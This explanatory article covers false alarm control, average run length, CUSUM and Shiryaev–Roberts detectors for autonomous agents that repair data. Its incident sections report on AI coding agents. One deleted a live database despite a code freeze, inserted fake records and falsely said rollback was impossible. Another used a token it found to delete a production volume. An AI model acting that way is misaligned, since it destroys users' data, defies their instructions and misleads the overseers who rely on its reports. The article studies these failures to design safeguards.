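# False alarm control before autonomous agents correct data

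## Monitoring agents, alarms and write actions

False alarm control is the branch of statistics that limits how often a monitoring system reports a change when nothing has changed. Factory inspectors faced this problem before computers existed. Stopping a production line at the first run of bad parts risks a false alarm, since the run may be due to chance, but waiting for certainty lets more bad parts ship if the fault is real.

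The usual data monitor is a script that compares today's numbers with last week's and sends someone a message when they differ too much. Some companies now give this job to software agents and let them repair the problems they find. This makes mistakes more serious and raises the question of how much evidence an agent should have before it changes the data.

*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) repeats the traditional definition of an agent as a system that, without constant supervision, observes its surroundings, reasons about how to reach its goals, and acts on the result. Recent agents reason with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, and connect it to tools that run code or query databases. The paper surveys 45 such agents built for data science. Most of them neglected monitoring, and over 90% had no explicit mechanism for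 trust or safety, though newer systems may do better.

### The monitoring loop

Suppose a retailer keeps 500 tables of orders, prices, stock and customers, and an agent checks every table once an hour. Without anyone approving the individual steps, the agent can quarantine records (move them where other programs don't read them), overwrite them or delete them.

Each hour, the agent starts by taking measurements. For a single table, it might record the number of new rows, the average price, or the share of missing values in an important column. A series of one such measurement over time is called a stream. Even with only one stream per table, the retailer's agent takes 12,000 measurements a day.

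The agent then compares each measurement with a baseline, a description of how the stream normally behaves, usually drawn from the past few weeks. If the gap is large enough, the agent raises an alarm to report that the data no longer behave as they did. Finding the cause is a separate step, called diagnosis. A supplier may have changed its file format, an import job may have failed partway through, customers may really be behaving differently, or the agent's own query may be broken.

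The agent acts only after diagnosis. An action, or write action, is any step by which an agent changes stored data or the system that produces it, such as overwriting, deleting, imputing (filling in missing values with estimates), rolling a table back to an earlier version or retraining a model. Finally, the agent measures again to see whether the stream has returned to its baseline.

That final check can pass even when the repair is wrong, because it uses the same measurement that found the fault. If the agent fills every gap in a column with a typical value, the share of missing values drops to zero and the check passes, whether or not the filled-in values are correct.

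### Outliers, drift and change points

An outlier is a single value far from the rest, such as one order for 40,000 umbrellas. Drift is a gradual, lasting change, as when the average order value rises over a year because prices are rising. Many practitioners use the word for any change, which makes it less useful. A change point is the unknown time at which the distribution of a stream (how often each possible value occurs) changes. If a supplier starts sending prices in cents instead of dollars at 3 a.m. on Tuesday, that time is the change point.

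Outliers can occur without a change point, because ordinary business occasionally produces a strange order. A change point can also produce no outliers, as when a column goes from two missing values per hundred rows to four and no individual row looks odd.

The alarm is a separate event from all of these. If it comes after a change point, the number of observations between the two is the detection delay. If it comes when no change has occurred, it is a false alarm.

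This definition is narrower than everyday usage. When the retailer raises its prices, the distribution changes, so an alarm for it is a true one. An agent that treats the new prices as errors and restores the old ones still ruins good data. Controlling false alarms therefore protects against one kind of error, but not the kind in which the alarm is right and the diagnosis is wrong.

### Weighing the evidence

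To judge whether a measurement is surprising, the agent needs the no-change distribution, which describes how often the stream would take each value if nothing had changed. Suppose one of the retailer's tables receives 100 new rows an hour, and each row independently has a 2% chance of a missing value. A typical hour then has two missing values, but about 5% of hours have five or more by chance, which is slightly more than one hour a day. Across 500 such tables, about 25 reach five missing values in any given hour. An agent that treated five missing values as proof of a fault would make about 600 needless repairs a day.

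Rarity under the no-change distribution is half of the evidence. The other half is how well some definite fault would explain the same measurement, and the likelihood ratio combines the two. It is the probability of the observed data if a given change has occurred, divided by their probability if it hasn't. Take a fault that doubles the rate of missing values from 2% to 4%. For an hour with k gaps in 100 rows,

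likelihood ratio = (0.04 / 0.02)^k × (0.96 / 0.98)^(100 − k).

Five gaps in an hour are about 4.5 times as probable with the fault as without it. If the next hour has two gaps, the ratio for that hour is about 0.53, which counts against the fault. If the hours are independent, the agent can multiply the two ratios to get a combined ratio of about 2.4.

A ratio of 4.5 means odds of 4.5 to 1 that the table is broken only if faults and healthy hours were equally common to begin with. If a fault of this kind begins once in several thousand hours, a ratio of 4.5 still leaves the table very probably healthy.

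Since the agent checks again every hour, it also needs a rule for when to stop watching and raise the alarm. Statisticians call such a rule a stopping time if it uses only what the agent has observed so far. For example, the agent could raise the alarm in the first hour when the running product passes 1,000. A rule that raises the alarm in the hour just before the gaps began to multiply isn't a stopping time, because the agent would need to know the future to apply it.

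Given enough hours, chance alone will push the hourly count of gaps past almost any fixed limit, so the error rate of a single check is a poor measure of a monitor that runs continuously. A common remedy is to report the average run length, which is the expected number of observations until the first alarm when nothing has changed.

These calculations depend on an accurate no-change distribution. Activity in a shop changes at night, on Saturdays and during sales. An agent whose baseline ignores the day of the week may well raise an alarm every weekend, and calculating the likelihood ratios more carefully won't fix that.

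### What changes when the monitor can write

When a monitor only sends messages, a false alarm takes a few minutes of the retailer's time. An engineer opens the table, sees five gaps, recalls that such hours happen and closes it. The engineer also checks the alarm independently, often with information the monitor didn't have, such as that a sale began that morning. Too many false alarms do harm because people stop reading the messages, but the data remain intact.

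If the agent acts on a false alarm, it deletes correct records or replaces them with invented ones. This may also destroy the evidence that the alarm was false, which makes the mistake harder to notice. Meanwhile, other programs use the corrupted table to place stock orders or send invoices, and restoring it later doesn't recall invoices already sent.

A write action also affects later alarms. Suppose the agent deletes the highest 1% of prices as errors. It then computes the next baseline from the remaining prices, so the baseline is narrower and prices that used to be ordinary look extreme. In this way, a single false alarm can cause a series of further false alarms.

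Speed makes this worse. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, writes in *Changelog #0288* (2026), "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." That hesitation was never a formal safeguard, but it gave people a moment to notice a problem. Giving an agent write access removes that moment unless somebody builds a replacement.

It may still be right for an agent to write in some cases. If prices arrive in cents and the shop displays them as dollars, customers will see prices a hundred times too high for as long as the agent waits. Some actions are also much easier to reverse than others. The retailer can usually undo a quarantine easily, but can't recover deleted data without a backup.

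### Replit, July 2025

The best-documented cases of agents damaging data while trying to fix something involve coding assistants rather than dedicated data monitors. Like a data monitor that makes corrections, these agents received a reading that looked wrong, diagnosed a cause and performed a write.

Replit sells a tool in which an AI agent builds applications from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app when the agent ran a command that deleted data from the live database, although Lemkin had forbidden all changes at the time. Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, dates the deletion to the eighth day of the project, while Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* dates it to the ninth. The usual count of the losses, records of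 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, appears in both the agent's own statement and SaaStr's account.

According to SaaStr, the agent saw database queries come back empty and inferred that the database had lost its contents. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* has the fullest quotation of what followed. When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had run `npm run db:push` and had considered this safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected".

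Drizzle is a library that keeps a database's structure (its tables and columns) in line with the definitions in a program's code. Its message therefore concerned structure, and gave no evidence about whether the rows were still there or whether the empty queries had looked in the right place. So a check of sorts preceded the write, but it did not test the inference. Counting the rows over a second connection would have come much closer to doing so.

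Probably nobody outside Replit can tell whether the alarm was false. If the database still held its data and the queries were faulty, the alarm was false and the write destroyed good data. But a push that finds no differences ordinarily has nothing to apply, so it is an unlikely cause of the loss. The agent had also told Lemkin that something must have cleared the data since the last login. Perhaps an earlier step had already emptied the tables, in which case the alarm was true and the agent misidentified the cause. Gil reports that by the fourth day the agent had begun overwriting the database with fake entries.

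The agent's explanation doesn't establish what happened, because it is not a log but text that a language model produced afterwards, under hostile questioning. The Stack points out that Lemkin published neither the exact prompts nor the whole sequence of events, and doubts that "production" is the right word for a project built so quickly. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, which was certainly wrong, since he then recovered the data (Fortune, 2025).

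Permissions also played a large part. SaaStr's staff had not realised that the app's development and live versions shared one database. The freeze consisted of instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters, with no mechanism to enforce them. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database. However, when the user publishes the app, structural changes from the development database carry over to the live one, and these can include deleted columns and tables.

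### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run their bookings. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Anysphere's Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate environment for testing. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent the request. The request deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

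Here the initial reading seems to have been correct, since no account disputes that the credentials failed to match. The agent also inferred that deleting the volume would solve the problem and that the volume belonged to staging alone. Neither inference was tested. In the explanation that Crane quotes, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking whether the environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. This too is a model's account after the event, but it fits *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Railway's own engineer, Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent used a token it found on the user's machine, that nobody had told it to delete a database, and that the interface carried out the deletion at once.

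The PocketOS incident was much more a permissions failure than a false alarm. The credential mismatch was real, so a stricter threshold for detecting it would have changed nothing. Either a token that couldn't delete volumes or a check of which environment the volume served would have prevented the incident.

The two companies disagree about whose failure it was. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and complains that Railway neither warned him that it had wider permissions nor offered a way to restrict them. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Information Age reported that when critics wrote that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered that the agent had found the access itself.

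Early coverage treated the loss as permanent, and Crane at first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Crane and Railway's chief executive both told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

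At the time of the incident, Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the API that the agent used allowed none. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API. According to Railway's documentation, its command for deleting files on a volume will not run when an AI agent invokes it, so a person has to run it.

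## Measuring false alarms: average run length and its alternatives

Permissions and backups limit the damage a wrong write can do, but not how often false alarms prompt an agent to make one. Limiting false alarms requires a way to measure them, usually the average run length (ARL). The ARL works well for many purposes, but two monitors with the same ARL can behave very differently in their first month.

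### Four measures

All four measures describe the same random quantity, T, the number of the check at which a monitor raises its first alarm. If the monitor never raises one, T is infinite. P∞ and E∞ stand for probability and expected value when the stream never changes, in which case every alarm is false.

- The average run length is E∞[T]. The operator asks for it to be at least some large number γ.
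- The probability of ever raising a false alarm is P∞(T < ∞). The operator asks for it to be at most α, say 5%, however long the monitor runs.
- The probability of a false alarm within a fixed window is P∞(T ≤ N), where N is a number of checks counted from the start.
- The local conditional probability is the largest value, over all points ℓ, of P∞(T ≤ ℓ + m | T > ℓ). In words, it is the chance that a monitor which has been quiet so far raises a false alarm in its next m checks, at the worst possible moment.

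Much of the theory uses ARL. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first minimax theory of change detection, published in 1971. Lorden looked for the detector with the shortest worst-case delay among all those with an ARL of at least γ. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) uses 1/ARL as the false alarm rate.

Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α also limits the probability in every window to α. It makes the ARL infinite, because T is infinite with probability at least 1 − α. A high ARL, however, doesn't limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) gives the example of independent checks that each raise a false alarm with probability 1/γ. The ARL is exactly γ, but a false alarm is certain to happen eventually.

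Limiting the local conditional probability of a false alarm also puts a lower bound on the ARL. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky, 2022) proves that if this probability is at most α for windows of m checks, the ARL is at least 1 + m(1 − α)/α. A 7% limit on every 30-day stretch of hourly checks (m = 720) therefore guarantees an ARL of at least about 9,570 checks. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* (Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre, 2019) gives a formula for a limit that covers only the first N checks. With the same 7% limit on the first 30 days alone (N = 720), the guaranteed ARL is N(1 − α), or about 670 checks, because false alarms are not limited after day 30.

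### An ARL of 10,000

Suppose the retailer's agent checks one stream in each of its 500 tables every hour, with an ARL of 10,000 checks. Each table would run for about 417 days on average before its first false alarm, but the 500 tables together would produce 0.05 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 hours. This long-run rate assumes that each monitor restarts after an alarm, and it holds even if the tables are related, because expected counts add up. An agent that wrote after every alarm would alter healthy tables about 440 times a year.

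The chance of a false alarm in a given month depends on how T varies around its mean. For many detectors T is roughly exponential, which means that the risk per check stays about constant however long the monitor has been quiet. The chance of a false alarm on one table within 30 days is then

1 − exp(−720 / 10,000) ≈ 7%.

Half of the tables would have their first false alarm by day 289, well before the mean of 417 days, because a minority of very long runs raises the mean.

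Pollak and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, justify this approximation for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, two standard detectors that accumulate evidence across checks. Where it holds, the ARL determines the whole distribution of T, so the choice between the ARL and a local probability is mostly a matter of convenience. However, the approximation is for high thresholds and assumes that the no-change distribution is correct.

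Observed alarm rates can differ widely from calculated ones. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies a change detector to the blood potassium of heart-attack patients. At a threshold with an ARL of about 180 measurements, the formula predicts alarms within 60 measurements for 28% of stable patients, but the detector raised them for 39% of the patients who survived. At a stricter threshold, with an ARL of about 1,203, the prediction was 5% and the observed share was 23%. The paper concludes that survivors' potassium levels also change, but by less. That may well be right, but a slightly wrong model of stable patients would also produce extra alarms, and the counts alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

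### What an average leaves out

Ramdas (2026) calls ARL "only a mean constraint" in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, and gives the example of a monitor that in effect tosses a coin, then raises its alarm at check 1 on heads and at check 7 on tails. Its ARL is 4, but half of its runs end in a false alarm at the first check.

Practical monitors can behave this way too. Ramdas also considers a control chart with a loose threshold for the first observation and a strict one afterwards. The chance of a false alarm is 10% at the first check and about 0.9% at each later one, which gives an ARL of 100, the same as a chart with a constant 1% risk. The loose first threshold helps if the measurements have already shifted when monitoring begins. It detects a one-standard-deviation shift immediately 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the constant-risk chart, but it raises the worst-case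 mean detection delay from about 10.8 observations to 11.5.

If the retailer ran such a monitor on each of its 500 tables, with the same 10% risk at the first check and later thresholds strict enough to bring the ARL to 10,000, about 50 healthy tables would raise alarms in the first hour. With a constant risk and the same ARL, it would take about 1,000 hours to reach 50 false alarms.

False alarms can also cluster late. Sokolov and colleagues use a monitor that raises no alarms for γ checks and then has a high chance of a false alarm at every check. It satisfies the ARL requirement, and it also satisfies a fixed-window limit if the window ends within those γ checks. The table below compares three monitors for one of the retailer's data tables, each with an ARL of exactly 10,000 hourly checks.

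| Risk of a false alarm | Ever | First 30 days | Worst 30 days, if quiet until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.01% per check | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% at the first check, then about 0.009% | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| None for 9,998 checks, then 50% per check | 100% | 0% | nearly 100% |

Kuhn and colleagues object that a large ARL doesn't keep the risk of a false alarm low at each particular time, and that T may vary widely around its mean. They also note that the ARL can be infinite for a detector that catches real changes in finite time. This can happen when the baseline is a mixture. For example, suppose a monitor raises a false alarm within a day on half of all new tables and never raises one on the other half, and the agent can't tell which kind it has. The mean time to a false alarm over both kinds is infinite, even though half of the tables have one on the first day.

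Relying on ARL alone also distorts comparisons between detectors. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) points out that a detector can appear fast simply because it often raises alarms before the change. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, constructs an extreme case. No test on a fixed number of observations can detect the change more often than it gives a false positive under some normal distribution, yet one monitor has an ARL of at least γ and a worst-case mean delay of at most two observations. It achieves this short delay only by raising early false alarms, with high probability, under some of the normal distributions, while rare and enormously long runs keep its average run length high.

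Both papers therefore add a limit on early false alarms. In Ramdas's version,

P∞(T ≤ n) ≤ n/γ for every n.

With γ = 10,000, the risk of a false alarm is at most 0.01% at the first check and 7.2% in the first 30 days. The 30-day limit is almost the same as the exponential figure but doesn't assume that run lengths are exponential. In the extreme case above, any monitor that meets this limit has a mean delay of at least γ/2. The limit doesn't replace the ARL requirement, because a monitor that raises its alarm at a random check among the first 10,000 also meets it but has an ARL of only about 5,000. An operator can require both, and e-detectors, which are running measures of evidence for a change, guarantee both.

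### The price of almost never being wrong

If the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, the chance of a cluster of false alarms is also at most 5%. The difficulty is that this 5% limit has to cover every check the monitor makes, however long it runs.

Song describes one way of doing so: start a new test at every check and give each test its own share of the 5%. The shares can't add up to more than 5%, so they have to shrink. Suppose the test that starts at check s gets 5% / (s(s + 1)), which makes the shares add up to exactly 5%. The test that starts at check 1 can raise an alarm once its likelihood ratio reaches 40, while the test that starts at check 10,000 needs a ratio of about 2 billion. In the retailer's table with 100 new rows an hour, an hour with five gaps multiplies the ratio by about 4.5. Three such hours in a row are enough for the first test to raise an alarm, but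 the test that starts at check 10,000, after 417 days, needs 15.

Bock (2007), in *Consequences of using the probability of a false alarm*, compared ARL with a fixed probability of any false alarm and found that, under the fixed probability, detection gets worse the later the change comes, with the expected delay tending to infinity. Raising the permitted probability almost to 100% doesn't prevent this. Yakir (1996), in *A lower bound on the ARL to detection of a change*, derived a limit on how quickly any detector under such a constraint can respond to a late change.

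The result is worse for monitors that don't know in advance which distributions are normal. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, show that in this setting the mean delay is infinite even for an early change. Suppose a healthy shop's average order value could be $40 or $50, so the agent must accept either as a baseline. If a table has averaged $50 from the start, the monitor must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm. Now suppose the average is $40 for 100 hours and then moves to $50. There is some chance, perhaps tiny, that the first 100 hours looked like $50 hours. The monitor may then never raise an alarm, as it would for a table that had always averaged $50. Any positive probability of an infinite delay makes the mean delay infinite.

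The argument holds only if any data possible under one distribution are also possible under the other, and if the operator would have accepted the new distribution as normal. It covers a great many changes in business data, but not a price of minus $5.

An infinite mean doesn't make such a monitor useless, since it may still catch nearly every change quickly. Saha and Ramdas replace the mean with a delay that the monitor stays within with high probability. For a shift in the average, this delay is roughly

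(log(1/α) + a term of order log t) / I,

where t is the check at which the change occurs and I measures how much evidence each observation carries. For a shift of size d in measurements with standard deviation σ, I = d²/(2σ²). The corresponding result for a detector with an ARL of 1/α has no log t term. So the stricter guarantee costs extra observations in proportion to the logarithm of the table's healthy history, which is often affordable.

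### A limit for a finite horizon

Few agents need a guarantee that lasts forever. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) fixes a horizon of N checks and requires the probability of a false alarm within it to be at most δF. It measures delay by latency, the smallest d for which the probability of a delay of d or more checks is at most δD, wherever in the horizon the change falls, provided at least d checks remain after it. If δF and δD are both 1%, an operator can promise at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the horizon and at least a 99% chance of detecting a change within the latency.

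For long horizons, they prove that no detector can have a latency much below

(log N + log(1/δF) + log(1 − δF − δD)) / K,

where K depends on how different the two distributions are. For a shift of one standard deviation in normally distributed data, K is 1. With N = 10,000 and both levels at 1%, the formula gives about 14 observations, and a horizon ten times as long adds only 2.3.

A detector with a constant threshold can meet the limit only if its threshold is tuned to the horizon. If the horizon is unknown, the probability of a false alarm climbs towards 100% as monitoring continues. Huang and Veeravalli instead let the threshold rise with the logarithm of the number of checks so far. In their simulations of the one-standard-deviation shift, with both levels at 1% and horizons from 5,000 to 100,000, latency grew in proportion to log N, consistent with the theory. The proven lower bound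 was loose, so the 14 observations are best read as a minimum.

The proof for the rising-threshold version of CUSUM bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The compromise is mostly in delay, as the operator accepts a small chance of missing the deadline and considers only changes within the horizon. When the distributions are unknown, latency can still grow as log N, but the detector first needs a stretch of healthy data, which must be longer for smaller changes.

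### Matching the measure to the write

Bock argues that the choice between ARL and a fixed probability should depend on how much harm false and late alarms cause. When an agent writes data, that harm depends largely on whether someone can undo the write, and for how long.

ARL suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as quarantining records. Each mistake does little harm, and the total grows with the number of mistakes, so the operator mainly needs to know the rate. At one false alarm every 20 hours, the retailer has to release about eight needless quarantines a week, which a person can handle. The limit on early false alarms is still worth adding, because without it 50 could arrive at once in the first hour.

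A fixed-window limit suits temporary write access. If the agent is allowed to overwrite records only during a two-week migration, N is 336 hourly checks, and its behaviour afterwards doesn't matter. Kuhn and colleagues recommend setting N to the length of the monitoring period when that period is bounded.

The local conditional probability is the better measure for an agent that overwrites or imputes values indefinitely while backups expire, because the operator needs the same protection in every recovery period, including one that begins after a year without alarms. With hourly checks and a 48-hour recovery period, like the one Railway now allows for deleted volumes, m is 48. At a constant risk of one in 10,000 per check, a single table has about a 0.5% chance of a false alarm per period, but 500 tables would produce an average of 2.4 false alarms. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the local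 conditional probability is hard to calculate, particularly for dependent data. When run lengths are close to exponential, the fixed-window probability is a workable substitute.

Permanent deletion calls for a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, because no later correct decision makes up for the loss. Slow detection is also easier to accept, since deletion can usually wait while the agent quarantines the suspect records. The limit has to cover the agent's whole working life, not just a single run of the monitor. If an agent computes a new baseline and restarts the monitor every week with a new 5% limit, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, assuming the weeks are independent and the probability each week is the full 5%.

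## Detecting a change quickly: CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and the cost of fewer false alarms

Once the operator has set a limit on false alarms, the detector should find real changes as quickly as that limit allows. Judging each measurement separately is slow. Suppose a stream follows a normal distribution and a fault raises its average by one standard deviation. If the agent raises an alarm only for a measurement so high that it occurs by chance once in 10,000 checks, the ARL is 10,000, but the agent takes about 305 checks on average to detect the fault. A detector that accumulates evidence from successive checks can have the same ARL and detect the fault in about 15 checks.

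The two classical detectors of this kind are CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, and Shiryaev–Roberts, which Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts devised independently in the 1960s. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Page wanted a scheme that was easy to use and performed well, and wasn't trying to prove that it was the best possible. Other statisticians proved decades later that it was.

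### The two procedures

Both procedures need the distribution of measurements when nothing has changed and a guess at their distribution after the change. At check n, the agent computes Λₙ, the likelihood ratio for the new measurement.

CUSUM adds up the natural logarithms of these ratios and returns to zero whenever the sum would become negative:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log Λₙ), starting from W₀ = 0.

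The agent raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Without the reset, a year of healthy hourly data could push the sum thousands of units below zero, and after a new fault it would take months to climb back up.

Shiryaev–Roberts works with the ratios themselves:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × Λₙ, starting from R₀ = 0.

The added 1 covers the case where the change began at the current check. R is therefore a sum of likelihood ratios, one for each possible change point, while CUSUM uses only the largest of them.

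The sum makes it easy to choose a safe threshold. Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, build on the fact that the expected value of Rₙ is exactly n when nothing has changed. The expected value of R at the first false alarm therefore equals the ARL. Since R has reached the threshold by then, the ARL is at least as large as the threshold, so a threshold of 10,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000. R tends to jump well past the threshold, so a lower threshold can achieve the same ARL. For a shift of one standard deviation, Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculate that a threshold of about 5,600 is enough for an ARL of 10,000.

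### Ten readings by hand

Suppose one of the retailer's tables records the average order value each hour. Without a fault, these readings have a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $4. The agent is watching for a fault that raises the mean to $54. If z is the number of standard deviations by which a reading exceeds $50, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is z − 0.5. In the table below, the fault begins after hour 5.

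| Hour | Reading | z | log Λ | CUSUM (W) | Shiryaev–Roberts (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $51.20 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | $46.80 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | $54.40 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | $48.40 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | $50.80 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | $56.40 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 8.6 |
| 7 | $52.80 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 11.7 |
| 8 | $57.60 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 51.6 |
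| 9 | $51.60 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| 10 | $56.00 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 132.1 |

Thresholds of 2.85 for CUSUM and 56 for Shiryaev–Roberts give an ARL of about 100. That is far too low for real use but suits a short example. Both scores fall just short of their thresholds in hour 8 and pass them in hour 10, a detection delay of five observations. No single reading is enough to identify the fault, since about 3% of healthy hours would match or exceed even the highest, $57.60.

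CUSUM also estimates when the change happened, taking the point just after its score was last at zero. Here that is after hour 5, which is correct. An agent quarantining bad records needs this estimate to decide how far back to go.

With an ARL of 10,000, the CUSUM threshold would be 7.36, so after ten hours the score would be about halfway there.

### What each procedure is best at

The delay varies from one run to the next and depends on when the change comes, so statisticians have had to choose which average delay to minimise. Let ν be the last check before the change and T, as before, the check of the first alarm. Three definitions matter here:

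- Lorden's delay is the largest value of E[(T − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, Xν] over every change point and every possible history of healthy measurements X₁, …, Xν. The ⁺ means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay.
- Pollak's delay is the largest value of E[T − ν | T > ν] over every change point. It averages over the histories in which the detector has stayed quiet, instead of taking the least helpful one.
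- The stationary delay is the average delay for a change in the distant future, when the detector has already raised many false alarms and restarted after each.

Lorden (1971) showed in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible delay under the first definition as the ARL grows. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that it is exactly optimal at every ARL.

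Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, proved that Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest stationary delay for every ARL. They consider an operator who badly wants to catch the real change and will tolerate many false alarms before it. This is a fairly good description of an agent that watches a table for years, as long as each false alarm does little harm.

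Pollak's definition was the hardest to work with. *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (Pollak, 1985) derived an almost optimal rule, a version of Shiryaev–Roberts that starts from a random value instead of zero. The problem was not solved exactly for any given ARL until *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026). Tajer fixes a delay, finds the largest ARL that any detector can achieve within that delay, and then searches for the smallest delay that permits the required ARL. This gives computable rules as close to the optimum as one likes. They resemble Shiryaev–Roberts, but the threshold and the amount added at each check, which is always 1 in Shiryaev–Roberts, both vary from check to check. For one model with yes-or-no data, Tajer proves that the optimum beats every version of Shiryaev–Roberts with a fixed starting value and a constant threshold.

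The choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts matters little for most data monitors. At an ARL of 10,000 and a shift of one standard deviation, Moustakides and colleagues report a worst-case delay of 14.8 observations for CUSUM and 15.7 for Shiryaev–Roberts. For each procedure, this delay is the same under Lorden's and Pollak's definitions. The stationary delays are 14.3 for CUSUM and 14.2 for Shiryaev–Roberts. The gap is wide only for very small shifts. At a hundredth of a standard deviation, the stationary delay is about 4,700 observations for CUSUM and about 4,000 for Shiryaev–Roberts, but few operators would wait that long for either.

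In *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity*, Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay (2012) ran CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts on real network traffic containing a faint attack, and Shiryaev–Roberts raised the alarm sooner. They conclude that it is the better detector. One attack is weak evidence for such a general claim, although the result agrees with the calculations for small shifts.

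### Why fewer false alarms cost so little delay

After a change, the CUSUM score climbs. Its average gain per observation is the average of log Λ under the new distribution, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one:

I = E_new[log(probability under new / probability under old)].

The divergence measures how much evidence a typical observation provides once the change has happened. Take the table that receives 100 rows an hour, where a fault doubles the rate of missing values from 2% to 4%. An hour after the fault has four gaps on average, so

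I = 4 × log(0.04 / 0.02) + 96 × log(0.96 / 0.98) ≈ 0.79.

In a healthy hour, with two gaps on average, the same calculation gives −0.63, so the score keeps falling back to zero until something changes.

If the score gains I per observation, it needs roughly a/I observations to reach a threshold a. To find the threshold for an ARL of γ, imagine that the agent starts a new test at every check. Each test multiplies the likelihood ratios from its own starting point onwards and raises an alarm if the product reaches γ. When nothing has changed, such a product has an expected value of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches γ is at most 1/γ. CUSUM with the threshold log γ raises its alarm at the moment when the first of these tests does. One new test begins per check, and each has at most a 1-in-γ chance of ever going wrong, so it is plausible that the first false alarm takes at least γ checks on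 average. Lorden proved that it does, and *Beyond boundaries* applies the result to CUSUM. Putting the two steps together gives

delay ≈ log(ARL) / I.

Lorden also proved that, for large ARLs, no detector can have a worst-case delay much below this.

Detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms because likelihood ratios multiply across observations. Raising the CUSUM threshold by 2.3 makes false alarms about ten times as rare, since random variation has to look like a fault for longer. Detecting a real fault takes only 2.3/I more observations, where I is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the fault begins.

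For a shift of size d in normally distributed data, I is again d²/(2σ²), as Johnson, Moriarty and Peskir explain in *Detecting Changes in Real-Time Data*. That is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation and 0.125 for half of one, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. The table compares the formula with the exact worst-case delays for CUSUM that Moustakides and colleagues computed. Their calculations stop at an ARL of 10,000, so the figures for 1,000,000 are their results plus the increase given by the formula.

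| Shift | ARL | Delay by the formula | Delay of CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 10,000 | 18 | 14.8 |
| 1 standard deviation | 1,000,000 | 28 | about 24 |
| ½ standard deviation | 10,000 | 74 | 48.6 |
| ½ standard deviation | 1,000,000 | 111 | about 85 |

The formula overstates the delay mainly because the threshold log γ is stricter than necessary, but its estimate of the increase in delay is roughly correct. When the ARL rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the exact delays grow by 4.6 and 18.1 observations, and the formula predicts 4.6 and 18.4.

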